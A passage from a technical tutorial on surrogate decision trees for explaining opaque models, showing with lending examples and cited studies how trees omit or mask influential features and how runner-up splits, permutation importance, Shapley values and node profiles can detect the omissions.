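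A tree limited to one split uses only income. It approves everyone with a sufficient income and agrees with the model in 88% of cases. In the other 12%, the tree approves people with sufficient incomes but high debts, whom the model refuses. A reader of this tree would conclude that a sufficient income is enough to get a loan, although the model also requires low debts.

Now suppose that 70% of applicants have sufficient income and 40% have low debts. The arithmetic is the same with the two features swapped, so the tree shows only debts. Only the mix of applicants has changed, not the lender's rule, so a feature's depth in the tree doesn't measure its influence.

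A common importance score, which adds up each feature's share of the improvement, doesn't solve this. A three-level tree for the lending model can split on payments, then on the job in both branches, then on savings in all four, and reproduce every score exactly. Payments accounts for 90.9% of the improvement, the job for 7.8% and savings for 1.4%. By this measure payments is nearly 12 times as important as the job, although their effects on the score are 0.5 and 0.4.

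Tight limits on a tree's size can also make the choice of features arbitrary. Suppose a model approves applicants who meet all of eight independent conditions, and 95% of applicants meet each one. A tree with three splits shows three of the conditions and agrees with the model in 81% of cases, but it omits the other five, which are just as necessary for approval. Because all eight conditions are equally good candidates for a split, chance variation in the sample determines which three appear in the tree.

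When a feature is omitted in this way, the tree has a leaf with mixed outputs and a good split still available. In the income tree, the model refuses 30% of the applicants in the "approve" leaf. A further split on debts would remove all the remaining impurity, which is 42% of the impurity at the root. No sensible minimum-improvement rule would reject such a split, so the size limit must have prevented it. The analyst can check for this by growing the tree one level deeper than the version she intends to publish.

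### Interaction without a main effect

The tree-growing algorithm compares features one at a time, so it can miss a pair of features that matter only together. Suppose a lender trusts new customers only with short loans and finds short loans to existing customers unprofitable. Its model approves an application if the applicant is an existing customer or the loan is short, but not both, a rule known as an exclusive-or.

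Suppose also that half the applicants are existing customers, and that half of the existing customers and half of the others want a short loan. Out of 1,000 applicants, 250 fall into each of the four combinations, and the model approves the applicants in two of these combinations.

| | Short loan | Long loan |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | Refuse | Approve |
| New customer | Approve | Refuse |

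The root impurity is 0.5. If the tree splits on customer status, the model approves half of the applicants on each side, so the impurity is still 0.5 and the gain is zero. The same is true for loan length. Neither feature is associated with the output on its own, but switching either entry reverses the decision for every applicant, which is the most influence a feature can have on a yes-or-no decision.

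Louppe calls a feature relevant if it carries information about the output once some set of other features is known, and marginally relevant if it carries information by itself. Customer status and loan length are relevant but not marginally relevant, and a greedy algorithm chooses its root split by marginal relevance alone.

In the procedure that Coadou describes, a node becomes a leaf if no split improves it, so the tree ends at the root and uses no features. Other programs split the root anyway. If the root happens to split on customer status, both branches then split on loan length, and these three splits reproduce the model perfectly. But if the file has 20 features, all equally likely to be chosen by chance, the root splits on customer status or loan length only one time in ten.

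The real odds may be worse, because features with many different values are more likely to be chosen by chance. Louppe repeated an earlier simulation of 120 cases in which the output was unrelated to any of five features. A numerical feature with a different value in every case got nearly three times the importance of a yes-or-no feature. He attributes this mainly to unreliable impurity estimates in small nodes, and says searching for the best split makes it worse. When no feature has a real advantage, the tree is therefore more likely to split on exact income than on customer status or loan length.

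An exact balance is unusual in practice, but a rough one can also keep influential features out of the tree. Suppose 60% of applicants want short loans, still regardless of customer status. The model now approves 40% of existing customers and 60% of new ones, so splitting on status lowers the impurity by 0.02, or 4% of its value at the root. A rule that requires a 5% reduction would still stop the tree before its first split. Growing a large tree and pruning it afterwards can avoid this.

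A leaf that stays mixed although no single split improves it is a sign of a hidden interaction. In a tree trained on real outcomes, the mix might only mean that some borrowers were unlucky, but an opaque model normally gives the same output for the same record. If the analyst has all of the model's inputs, two people in the leaf who get different decisions must therefore have records that differ in some way that matters. The difference could be a finer cut on a feature the tree already uses. If she has ruled that out, she can try features in pairs. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 190 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Interactions among three or more features take longer to find, because there are more combinations to check and every smaller combination may show no gain.

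### Influence confined to a small group

A feature can decide the outcome for a few people and make no difference to anyone else. Suppose a model approves applicants with a clean payment record, except that anyone under 21 also needs a guarantor. Of 1,000 applicants, half have a clean record, half have a guarantor, and 40 are under 21. These three traits are independent.

Switching the guarantor entry reverses the decision for the 20 applicants (2% of the total) who are under 21 and have a clean record, and does not change it for the other 980.

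A tree with one split, on the payment record, agrees with the model in 99% of cases. It is wrong only about the ten young applicants with a clean record and no guarantor. The best next split separates the under-21s from the other applicants with a clean record and lowers the impurity by 0.0096, or 1.9% of the root's 0.4998. The guarantor becomes useful only after that split. Among all applicants with a clean record, a guarantor split would lower the impurity by less than 0.1% of the root's value, but among the 20 under-21s it separates approvals from refusals perfectly.

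The guarantor therefore appears only if the tree has at least three levels, accepts improvements below 2%, and allows leaves of ten cases. Many settings that seem reasonable would exclude it. TREPAN's rule for choosing the next leaf to split would give the clean-record leaf a priority of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. If other parts of a larger tree had more disagreement, TREPAN might never split this leaf.

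Methods that sample inside a node can relieve the shortage of applicants by creating as many under-21s as the analyst wants, but only once the tree has split on age. Before then, they create applicants of all ages in roughly the usual proportions, so the effect remains just as faint. An analyst who suspects that the model treats young applicants differently would do better to grow a separate tree for the under-21s.

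Something like this may happen in real medical data. Arwade and Olafsson (2021), in *Sub-Setting Algorithm for Training Data Selection in Pattern Recognition*, predicted the chance of survival for 3,013 patients who were drowsy when admitted to hospital with a stroke. They trained their trees on patient data instead of an opaque model's outputs, but masking and small groups affect both kinds of tree. In the tree for all patients, stroke type was the fourth-best candidate at the root, with 56% of the best candidate's gain, but the finished tree never used it.

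Arwade and Olafsson then put similar patients into 14 groups, averaging about 200 each, and grew a tree for each group. Six of these trees split on stroke type, three of them at the root. In one group of 244 patients, the tree for all patients was right 31% of the time. The group's own tree, which relied mainly on stroke type and blood pressure, was right 61% of the time in cross-validation, which tests a tree on cases held back from its training.

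This suggests that stroke type matters more for some patients than for others, but the evidence isn't very strong. A tree with 200 patients and 20 available features can easily pick up a feature by chance, and there are 14 trees. The grouping procedure also excluded neighbours whom a simple model had misclassified, so the groups are tidier than a hospital's real patients. Trees for random groups of similar size had an average accuracy of 46%, against 65% for these groups, which is a good reason to think that the groups have some real structure. Counting how often stroke type appears in the trees for random groups would be more informative. Masking could also be part of the explanation, if the features that beat stroke type at the root carry much of the same information.

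If a surrogate tree's disagreements with the model have something in common, the tree may have omitted a feature that influences only a small group. In the guarantor example, the one-split tree gets only ten people wrong, but all ten are under 21, have a clean record and lack a guarantor. A single missing rule would be a less likely explanation if the errors were scattered among many kinds of applicant.

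### What extra depth cures and what it costs

A deeper tree brings back some of these features but not others. For each omitted feature, the table gives the smallest tree that makes full use of it and the minimum-improvement rule that would still exclude it. The percentages are shares of the variance or impurity at the root.

| Omitted feature | Tree needed | A rule keeps it out if it demands more than |
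|---|---|---|
| Debts | 2 levels, 2 splits | 42% |
| Steady job | 2 levels, 3 splits | 3.9% |
| Guarantor | 3 levels, 3 splits | 1.9% |
| Savings, in the lending model | 3 levels, 7 splits | 0.6% |
| Customer status and loan length | 2 levels, 3 splits | 0% |

Allowing a deeper tree is enough to include debts. Including the job and savings also requires lowering the minimum improvement for a split, and including the guarantor requires allowing small leaves as well. A tree needs only two levels to include customer status and loan length, but the algorithm must first make a split that appears worthless, and it must choose the right one.

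A deeper tree can't help if two features coincide in every case, as payments and job do in the file of 900 matching applicants. The analyst then needs cases in which the two features differ.

A surrogate is a single tree that always takes the best available split, so making it deep enough to hold every relevant feature does not guarantee that they will all appear. Louppe proves a guarantee of this kind for an infinite collection of trees that pick their features at random and have unlimited data. Every relevant feature gets some importance in those trees as long as they are at least as deep as the number of relevant features. This includes features that work only in combination, because a random choice will sometimes put one below the other.

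Trees quickly become harder to read as they get deeper. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a full tree of ten levels has 1,023 splits. A reader can follow one applicant through that tree in ten tests, but to learn how the model uses a feature, the reader has to find every split on that feature and compare them across branches.

A tree is also harder to read when it repeats the same effect in several branches. In the lending formula, savings add 0.1 to everyone's score. The full tree shows this as four separate splits, each with a gap of 0.1 between its leaves, and the reader has to notice that all four express the same fact. If a model added up ten yes-or-no features with different weights, a tree could need 1,023 splits to reproduce it. Numerical features make the problem worse, because a tree can only approximate a smooth effect in steps. Coadou notes that a tree also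 handles linear correlations between features by successive approximations, which make it more complex without improving its performance.

Deep trees can also include features that don't matter. In another version of Louppe's simulation, the output depended weakly on one yes-or-no feature and not on the other four. Trees with a single split gave that feature nearly six times the importance of each of the others. In deeper trees, the irrelevant features scored higher because of noise. Louppe built these trees from only 120 cases, and an analyst who can query an opaque model can get many more. But unless she increases the number of queries as the tree grows, some of the new features in the lower levels will be there by chance.

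As a compromise, an analyst can grow a large tree for checking and a small one for reading. If the guarantor appears only in the large tree, she can query the model on more young applicants to see whether the split holds up. If it does, she can mention the rule beside the small tree, which is easier to read than two more levels of branches.

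## Listing the features the tree may have omitted

Since a larger tree reveals only some of the omitted features, the analyst needs another way to find the rest. She can get a better list of suspects by combining the splits that the tree rejected with a direct test of the model:

1. At each node, list the splits that nearly won and the splits that divide the cases in nearly the same way as the winner.
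2. Remove a feature that the tree uses, grow the tree again, and note what replaces it.
3. Shuffle one feature at a time in the records that go to the model, and measure how much the outputs change.
4. Flag every feature that matters to the model and doesn't appear in the tree.

Steps 1 and 2 can usually reuse cases the analyst has already run through the model. Step 3 needs new queries and is the only step that measures influence.

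### Runner-up and stand-in splits

A runner-up split is one the algorithm tried at a node and rejected because another split did better. At the root of the lending tree, the algorithm chose the split on payments, which removes 90.9% of the variance. The runners-up are the splits on job (86.5%), home ownership (32.7%) and savings (1.4%).

A stand-in split is the split on another feature that sends the most cases to the same side as the winning split. Breiman and colleagues called it a "surrogate split", and most software still does, although it is unrelated to surrogate trees. It is usually used to handle missing data. If an applicant's payment record is blank, for example, the tree can use the applicant's job to choose a branch.

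Breiman's measure of association scores the imitation. MathWorks, which makes the numerical software MATLAB, gives it in this form:

λ = [min(*P*_L, *P*_R) − (1 − *P*_LL − *P*_RR)] / min(*P*_L, *P*_R).

*P*_L and *P*_R are the shares of the node's cases that the chosen split sends left and right. *P*_LL is the share that both splits send left, and *P*_RR the share that both send right. A rule that sent every case to the larger side would send a share min(*P*_L, *P*_R) of them the wrong way. λ is the proportion of those errors that the stand-in avoids. The payments split sends half the applicants each way, and the job split agrees with it for 90% of them, so λ = (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8. λ is 0.6 for home ownership, which agrees for 80%, and zero for savings.

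The two lists can differ a lot. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019) describes a widely used tree program that prints both, with an example of 146 prostate-cancer patients. The example tree predicts real outcomes instead of a model's outputs, but the lists work in the same way. The root splits on tumour grade. The Gleason score, another way of grading tumours, achieves 81% of the gain from the grade split and has an association of 0.67 with that split. Ploidy, which describes the chromosome sets in the tumour's cells, achieves 74% of the gain with an association of only 0.15, so it divides the patients differently. The finished tree uses ploidy lower down but never uses the Gleason score, which divides the patients in much the same way as grade. A feature that scores high on both lists is the most likely to have been masked.

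Some importance scores give features credit for their stand-in splits. In Breiman's original version, as Louppe describes it, each feature gets the gain of its stand-in at every node. Therneau and Atkinson's program gives a feature the full gain wherever it is chosen for the split, and the gain multiplied by the association wherever it is a stand-in. Without credit for stand-ins, two near-duplicate features would divide the credit and both would look less important than they are. By this measure, the Gleason score gets 20 points out of 100, the third-highest total, although the tree never chooses it for a split.

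The same rule applied to the one-split lending tree gives payments 42 points, the job 33 and home ownership 25. It identifies the job, but it also gives a quarter of the points to home ownership, which the model doesn't use.

Also listing the candidate splits at the leaves helps to separate the two. In either leaf, splitting on the job would remove 85% of the remaining variance. Splitting on home ownership would remove none, because home owners are no more likely to have a steady job than other applicants with the same payment record. Real data rarely separate features this cleanly. If home ownership were correlated with the job even among applicants with the same payment record, splitting on it would reduce the variance in the leaves too.

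A stand-in that barely beats the majority rule means little, because a numerical feature unrelated to the winning split can beat that rule by one case just by cutting off the single largest or smallest value. By Therneau and Atkinson's formula, the chance of this is 51% when 70% of cases go one way. Their program therefore requires a stand-in to send at least two cases to each side, which is still a weak requirement.

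### Removing a feature and growing again

When the analyst removes the payments column from the data used to build the lending tree, the tree splits first on job instead, which works almost as well. The model still receives complete records, so its scores don't change.

She then restores payments and repeats the process for every other feature the tree uses. She should remove near-duplicate features together. If a file lists both monthly and annual income, removing only one lets the tree use the other in its place, and any feature that both were masking stays hidden.

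A feature that enters the tree after another is removed may not influence the model. Suppose the analyst removes payments and allows two levels. The new tree splits on the job at the root and on home ownership in both branches, because home ownership carries information about the missing payment record. The two home ownership splits explain another 2.0% of the variance, while savings would have explained 1.4%. The tree therefore includes home ownership, which has no influence on the model, ahead of savings, which has some.

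It can also find nothing. In the exclusive-or example, where the model approves existing customers with long loans and new customers with short ones, neither feature has any gain at the root or any association with the other, so neither would stand out as a runner-up, a stand-in or a replacement.

### Shuffling the model's inputs

Permutation importance tests the model directly. The analyst takes real records, shuffles one column so that each applicant receives another applicant's value, leaves the other columns unchanged, and runs the altered records through the model.

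The usual version compares predictions with true outcomes. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, define it as the average error after shuffling minus the average error before. They prove that for a perfect predictor, with squared error, this equals the mean squared change in the model's output. Few models predict the world perfectly, but someone studying *f* can use *f*'s own outputs as the target, and then the error before shuffling is zero by construction. The importance of feature *j* is simply

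*I*ⱼ = average of [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *j* shuffled)]².

In the lending example, shuffling a column changes the entry for about half the applicants. Shuffling the job column moves those applicants' scores by 0.4, so its importance is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. The importance is 0.125 for payments, 0.005 for savings and 0 for home ownership. If a yes-or-no feature is true of half the cases and has the same effect on everyone, the analyst can recover the size of its effect by doubling the importance and taking the square root, which gives 0.4 for the job.

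Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that, for unrestricted shuffling, this importance is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. The proof applies to the whole population, and a sample can miss an effect confined to a few people. For the model that requires a guarantor from applicants under 21, shuffling the guarantor column among 1,000 applicants reverses about ten decisions, an importance of 0.01. With only 50 applicants, one of whom is under 21 with a clean record, there is an even chance that shuffling changes no decisions.

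Shuffling also finds features that you can't find from the tree's own records. In the exclusive-or example, shuffling either column reverses about half of all decisions. In the file of 900 applicants whose payment and job columns always match, a tree can copy every score without using the job column. Shuffling the job column breaks the match, and the job's importance is 0.08, as before.

One pass over 1,000 applicants with 20 features takes 20,000 queries. Repeating each shuffle several times and averaging the results reduces the noise, which is already small. For example, each shuffle of the job column changes about 500 entries, give or take 16.

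Borgonovo and colleagues object that free shuffling can create impossible records, such as retired children. A common alternative is conditional permutation, which draws the new value from those that are plausible given the rest of the record (*Disentangled Feature Importance*, 2025). The same paper notes that free shuffling ignores the correlation among features and "may lead to uncontrolled type-1 errors", or false positives. Shuffling can produce these errors when we test which features predict real outcomes, but not when we test whether *f* uses a feature, because a model that ignores a column gives the same output whatever the column holds.

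That danger arises when shuffling is used to find which features predict real outcomes. Shuffling can't falsely show that *f* uses a feature, because a model that ignores a column gives the same output whatever values the column holds.

Conditional permutation can underestimate a feature's importance when features are correlated. If the analyst redraws each applicant's job entry from applicants with the same payment record, only 18% of the entries change, and the job's importance falls from 0.08 to 0.029. If payments and job agreed for 99% of applicants, it would fall to 0.003, below the 0.005 for savings, although the job would still move the score four times as far as savings would. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes this underestimate and notes that conditional permutation estimates the same quantity as dropping the feature, refitting the model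 and recording the loss of accuracy. Conditional permutation therefore tends to miss the same masked features that the tree misses, so plain shuffling is the better first screen.

### Shapley values

Shapley values are the other common way to rank a model's features. They come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. When an applicant's features are revealed one at a time, how much each one adds to what is already known depends on the order. A feature's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order.

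When features are correlated, what counts as "known" makes a large difference. In the conditional version, revealing one feature also gives information about the features that are still hidden. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Shapley importance of this kind spreads shared information over correlated features. In the lending model, home ownership gets importance this way even though it isn't in the formula. Each set of features is measured here by how much of the variance in scores it explains, and savings can be set aside because they are independent of everything else. Home ownership comes first in a third of the orders and explains 0.061. In a sixth of them it follows only the job and adds 0.004. In the remaining half it comes after payments and adds nothing. The average is 0.021, more than eight times the 0.0025 for savings.

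The marginal version fills in the hidden features with values drawn from the whole population, regardless of the revealed features' values. Home ownership then gets a value of exactly zero. In an example with three correlated features, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) finds that the marginal values equal the model's own term for each feature, while the conditional values change with the correlation.

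Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, prefers the conditional version for finding which features carry information about a prediction, but accepts the marginal version as legitimate for a different question, about intervening on the inputs. Finding omitted features is a question about intervention, so the marginal version is the right one here, and the analyst should check which version her software uses. Because 20 features can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, programs usually sample the orders or take shortcuts. For the lending model, marginal Shapley values give the same ranking as shuffling, so they are worth the extra effort mainly when she also wants to know how each feature affected a particular applicant.

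### Comparing the tree with the model

The tree's features also need a ranking, usually by each feature's share of the tree's total improvement. *Fair Feature Importance Scores for Interpreting Tree-Based Methods and Surrogates* (Little, Lina and Allen, 2023) gives the formula. A feature that the tree never splits on scores zero. The table shows these scores alongside the other evidence for the one-split lending tree.

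| Feature | Variance its split would remove at the root | Association with the payments split | Share of the tree's improvement | Mean squared change in the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 90.9% | (chosen) | 100% | 0.125 |
| Steady job | 86.5% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Savings | 1.4% | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Home ownership | 32.7% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The job is the most likely important omission. It ranks second for the model but is missing from the tree, and its association of 0.8 with payments suggests that payments masked it. The tree also omits savings, a minor feature whose absence a reader might reasonably accept. Home ownership seemed a possible omission because it was a runner-up, but shuffling its values rules it out.

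The comparison can also reveal features that the tree uses but the model doesn't. In the preferred-customer example, where staff mark anyone who passes at least two of three checks, the tree splits only on the mark, which the model never uses. Shuffling the mark doesn't change the model's scores, but shuffling any of the checks does.

Shuffling is still needed even when a surrogate tree matches the model's predictions precisely. The tree grown on the 900 matching applicants reproduces every score but gives the job no importance. Little and colleagues argue that readers can be more confident in a tree's feature scores when the match is precise. That is reasonable up to a point, since a tree that matches badly is a poor guide to the model.

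### Grouping correlated features

Another approach is to stop the tree from choosing among correlated features. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) puts related features into groups, called concepts, and makes each node draw all its tests from one group. Experts can define the groups, or a program can form them from correlations. The program adds a feature to a group only if its absolute correlation with every existing member reaches a threshold, which was 0.9 in the paper's experiment. The tree then grows as in TREPAN, with nodes that can combine several tests.

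They tried it on FRED-MD, a database of more than 700 records covering 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. The opaque model was a random forest of 200 trees that predicted whether unemployment had fallen since the previous month. The surrogates had at most ten nodes. The table gives the surrogates' average fidelity, which is the percentage of held-out months on which the surrogate and the forest agreed.

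| Most tests allowed per node | TREPAN | Concept Tree, expert groups | Concept Tree, correlation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 65 | 71 |
| 3 | 72 | 76 | 75 |
| 5 | 71 | 73 | 71 |

The results varied by 2 to 9 percentage points across the five rounds of testing, and Renard and colleagues say the experiment doesn't allow a final conclusion. Grouping seems to have reduced fidelity only slightly when nodes could combine tests. It did worse with one test per node, perhaps because the method lets each group appear only once on any path, a rule the researchers call "probably too severe".

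The correlation-based tree showed readers more about how the features were related. Directly below its root, the TREPAN tree tested growth in civilian employment on one branch and growth in total non-farm employment on the other, as if they were separate findings. The correlation-based tree put both in one group, which suggests that they are interchangeable. The evidence that this makes trees easier to understand is weak, because it rests on economists' judgement and not on a test with readers.

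Grouping shows which features are correlated, but not which of them the model uses. The groups also depend on the correlation threshold. Payments and job have a correlation of 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep them separate, and job could still be left out. A threshold of 0.8 would group them even if the model used only one. The analyst still has to shuffle each feature in a group separately to see whether the model uses it.

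### Features missing from the checker's data

All of this assumes that the checker has every feature the model receives, but she may not. A lender might add information from a credit bureau before running the model, or an auditor might have only a file of past scores.

If two applicants have identical records in the file but different scores, either the model uses a feature missing from the file or its outputs are partly random. For example, in a lending file without the job column, two applicants could both have a clean record and no savings, yet score 0.9 and 0.5. However, exact matches are rare in files with many numerical features.

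Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) devised a statistical test for this situation in *Distill-and-Compare*. It requires no queries to the opaque model, only a file that contains the model's scores and the true outcomes. The checker trains two models on the same features: a mimic that predicts the scores and an outcome model that predicts the true outcomes. If the opaque model used a missing feature that also helps to predict outcomes, the mimic and the outcome model should make errors on the same people, so the sizes of their errors should be positively correlated.

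Suppose the job column is missing and a steady job actually makes repayment more likely. The mimic gives everyone with a clean record a score of about 0.91, which is far too high for the 50 without a steady job, who average 0.55. The outcome model also predicts that too many of those 50 will repay, so both models make large errors on the same small group.

Tan and colleagues applied the test to four risk scores. For COMPAS, using the Broward County records that ProPublica obtained, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, and two rank-based measures gave similar results. For a Chicago police score, Lending Club's loan grades, and a simple formula for New York police stops, no interval went above 0.03. They concluded that the ProPublica data probably lacks one or more key features that COMPAS uses.

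Other results support this. On the COMPAS scale of 1 to 10, a linear model, a random forest and two versions of a model that adds up a curve for each feature all had a typical error of about 2. The flexible models did no better than the linear one, so the error probably didn't arise because the mimics were too simple. A shortage of cases wasn't the main cause either, since adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

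They also checked whether their mimics separated used features from unused ones. The New York formula uses three of 40 features, and the mimic recovered those three weights and gave the rest zero. The Chicago file has 16 features, and the police say their model uses eight of them. The mimic gave importance only to those eight, although some of the unused features, which included race and sex, were informative in the outcome model. This is encouraging evidence about additive mimics, which can give weight to every feature at once, whereas a tree has to pick one feature at each node. It doesn't validate the test for missing features. One could check that test by deleting one of the three features the formula uses from the New York file and seeing whether the correlation appears.

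A correlation near zero doesn't prove that the file is complete. The test can't detect a missing feature that is unrelated to outcomes, such as an arbitrary penalty for applying on a Monday, and it is less likely to detect one that other features in the file predict well. A positive correlation can also occur when no feature is missing, because two models of the same type may make errors on the same people if neither can represent some interaction between features.

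A small surrogate tree would be a bad choice of mimic for this test, which doesn't require a readable one. The one-split lending tree makes its largest errors on people whose payment record and job don't match, even when the job column is in the file. Pairing that tree with an equally small outcome tree could produce correlated errors, which would suggest that the data lacks a feature when only the tree lacks it. Using a large random forest for both the mimic and the outcome model would reduce that risk.

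## Profiling the cases at each node

Shuffling the job column shows that the lending model uses the applicant's job, but not where in the tree its omission matters or for which applicants. To find out, the analyst has to look at the cases in each node. A node profile summarises the number of cases, the model's outputs for them, and how they compare with other cases on every feature, including those the tree never uses.

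### The procedure

1. Run a set of real cases down the tree. At each node, record how many arrive and what share of all cases they make up.
2. Record the model's outputs for those cases. For scores, keep the whole distribution as well as the average. For decisions, record the share approved.
3. Record the distribution of every feature in the node. Compare it with the distribution in the sibling node (the other branch of the same split) and in the whole population.
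4. Divide the node's cases by each feature in turn and compare the average outputs of the two groups. The difference is the within-node contrast.
5. Run an intervention test on any feature with a noticeable contrast. Change that feature alone in the node's records, query the model again, and record how far each output moves.

For a yes-or-no feature *j*, the two measures are

contrast = average *f*(*x*) over the node's cases with *j* − average *f*(*x*) over those without *j*,

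effect = average of [*f*(*x* with *j* = 1) − *f*(*x* with *j* = 0)] over all the node's cases.

The contrast compares two groups of people, who may differ in other ways too, while the intervention test compares each record with an altered copy of itself. Contrasts need no new queries to the model, so an auditor who has only a file of past scores can still compute them.

For a numerical feature, the analyst can compare cases above and below the node's median. If the effect might rise and then fall, she should use several bands. In the intervention test, she can try several values that occur among the node's real cases. The profile should also include features the tree already uses, because a split such as "income above 30,000" leaves a wide range of incomes on each side.

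Changing a feature that the tree never uses leaves the case in the same leaf, so the tree's output stays the same even if the model's output changes.

Step 3 needs real cases. If the analyst instead drew each feature independently, as TREPAN does, half the applicants in every branch of the lending tree would have a steady job, and the profile would not describe the real applicants.

### Profiling the one-split lending tree

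The tree splits on payments and sends 500 applicants down each branch. The table gives the percentage of applicants who have each unused feature, followed by the contrast and the effect, which are the same in both branches.

| Feature | Clean-record branch | Missed-payments branch | Contrast | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 90% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Home ownership | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
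| Savings | 50% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Composition alone is a poor guide to which features the tree has omitted. Home ownership differs by 60 percentage points between the branches even though the model ignores it, while savings add 0.1 to the score but don't differ between the branches at all. The composition columns show only which features are correlated with the payment record, and the analyst already knows that from the list of stand-in splits.

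The contrasts correct both mistakes. Among applicants with a clean record, home owners and non-owners both average 0.91, because 90% of each group have a steady job. Applicants with savings average 0.96 and those without average 0.86. Those with a steady job average 0.95 and those without one average 0.55.

The composition of a branch still helps explain what its score means. The tree gives everyone with a clean record a score of 0.91, but this is the average for a group in which nine out of ten people also have a steady job. The 50 people in the branch without one score 0.5 or 0.6, so the 0.91 doesn't reflect paying on time alone.

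A gap in the distribution of the outputs also suggests that the tree has left out something important. In the clean-record branch, 450 scores are 0.9 or 1.0 and 50 are 0.5 or 0.6, with none in between. The analyst can compare the people on either side of the gap. Everyone above it has a steady job and no one below it does, while savings and home ownership are equally common on both sides.

In the income-and-debts example, the model approves applicants who have sufficient income and low debts, and the one-split tree uses only income. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 reach the sufficient-income node, where the model approves 70% of them. Low debts are equally common in both branches, at 70%, so comparing the branches' composition does not expose debts as the omitted feature. But an analyst who divides the node by debts finds that the model approves all 280 applicants with low debts and none of the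 120 with high debts, a contrast of 100 percentage points, which is the largest possible.

In the other branch, the same contrast is zero because the model refuses everyone with insufficient income. Across all applicants, the contrast is 40 points. Calculating it separately for each node shows that debts decide the outcome only for applicants with sufficient income, which the overall figure would hide.

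### When a contrast misleads

A second lending population differs from the first only in that home ownership agrees with the job, instead of the payment record, for 80% of applicants and has no other connection to payments. The model is the same.

In the clean-record branch, 370 applicants own a home, and 360 of them have a steady job. Of the 130 non-owners, 90 have one. The shares are 97% and 69%, so owners score higher on average by

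0.4 × (0.973 − 0.692) = 0.11.

Home ownership now has a larger contrast than savings, which the model uses. But an intervention test shows that the model does not use home ownership, since no score changes when the analyst switches it in all 500 records and leaves everything else alone.

For a model that adds up weighted yes-or-no features, the general formula is

contrast for *j* = *w*ⱼ + Σ *w*ₖ × (share with *k* among cases that have *j* − share with *k* among cases that don't),

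where *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* and the sum covers all the other features. The part after *w*ⱼ can also be negative, which creates a worse problem. Suppose a model adds 0.4 for a steady job and deducts 0.2 for a car loan. In one node, 75% of applicants with a car loan have a steady job, compared with 25% of those without. The contrast for the car loan is −0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0. If the analyst tests only features with a noticeable contrast, she will miss a feature that lowers everyone's score by 0.2.

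If she has enough queries, she should therefore test every feature. For yes-or-no features, this takes no more queries than one pass of shuffling, because each applicant falls in exactly one leaf and she can sort the results by node afterwards. If she has fewer queries, contrasts help her decide which features to test first.

Like shuffling, an intervention can create a record unlike any real one. In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) call the equivalent problem in trees trained on invented cases "phantom branches". A simple check for an intervention test is to look at which real cases the branch contains. The clean-record branch contains 50 real applicants without a steady job, so removing the job from a record there produces a kind of applicant the lender does see. If the branch contained none, the test would still show that the model responds to the job, but the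 response might never affect anyone.

### Fitting a linear model inside each node

Contrasts measure one feature at a time, but a linear model can fit all the features together without new queries. It finds the weights that, added up for each case, best reproduce the outputs. Inside the clean-record branch, the weights are 0.4 for having a job, 0.1 for savings and 0 for home ownership. They stay the same even when home ownership is correlated with having a job, because the 90 non-owners with a job and the 10 owners without one make it possible to separate the two effects.

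Model-based trees fit a small model, usually linear, at each node instead of a single average, so a feature can appear in the explanation even if the tree never splits on it. For the lending model, the linear model at the root reproduces every score, so the tree needs no splits, whereas an ordinary tree needs seven. Splits are necessary only where a linear model fits badly, either because the effect of one feature depends on another or because an effect is curved.

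Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, four algorithms of this type. SLIM tries every possible split, fits a linear model on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. The other three use a statistical test to choose a feature before they look for a cut-point. GUIDE, for instance, checks whether the node's linear model tends to predict too high for some values of a feature and too low for others.

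SLIM's search can find interactions that an ordinary tree misses. In the exclusive-or example, splitting on customer status or loan length alone does not improve an ordinary tree. But after a split on customer status, loan length predicts every decision on each side, with opposite signs. SLIM selects this split immediately because it reduces the error to zero.

Herbinger and colleagues tested the algorithms on data generated from three invented formulas, repeating each test 100 times. In one test, the output was *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + 3*x*₂*x*₃ plus a little noise, and the opaque model was XGBoost, a widely used boosting program. SLIM's trees averaged an R² of 0.963 on test data with about two leaves, and 0.991 with about 14. Most of the agreement therefore came from the linear models, and the extra leaves only approximated the smooth interaction between *x*₂ and *x*₃.

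In another formula, a yes-or-no feature changed the effect of a numerical one. With the same opaque model and one choice of settings, SLIM and GUIDE always produced the four leaves needed to represent the formula. MOB and CTree mostly split on the numerical feature instead, which gave them more leaves and lower fidelity. A reader looking only at the splits in those trees could easily overlook the yes-or-no feature, whose influence would appear as a weight that changes from leaf to leaf.

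#### Results with correlated features

Herbinger and colleagues drew their features independently, so their comparison doesn't test masking. One of them, Loibl, studied correlated features in a 2023 master's thesis, *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*. Loibl used the same formula, *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + 3*x*₂*x*₃, but made *x*₁ and *x*₃ correlated. Since *x*₁ isn't part of the interaction, a tree that splits on it has confused it with *x*₃. The table gives the percentage of 250 trees that made this mistake. Trees labelled "outcomes" learned directly from the noisy data, and those labelled "model" were surrogates.

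| Algorithm | Outcomes, correlation 0.1 | Outcomes, correlation 0.5 | Outcomes, correlation 0.9 | Model, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 8.8 | 15.2 | 32.8 | 0 |
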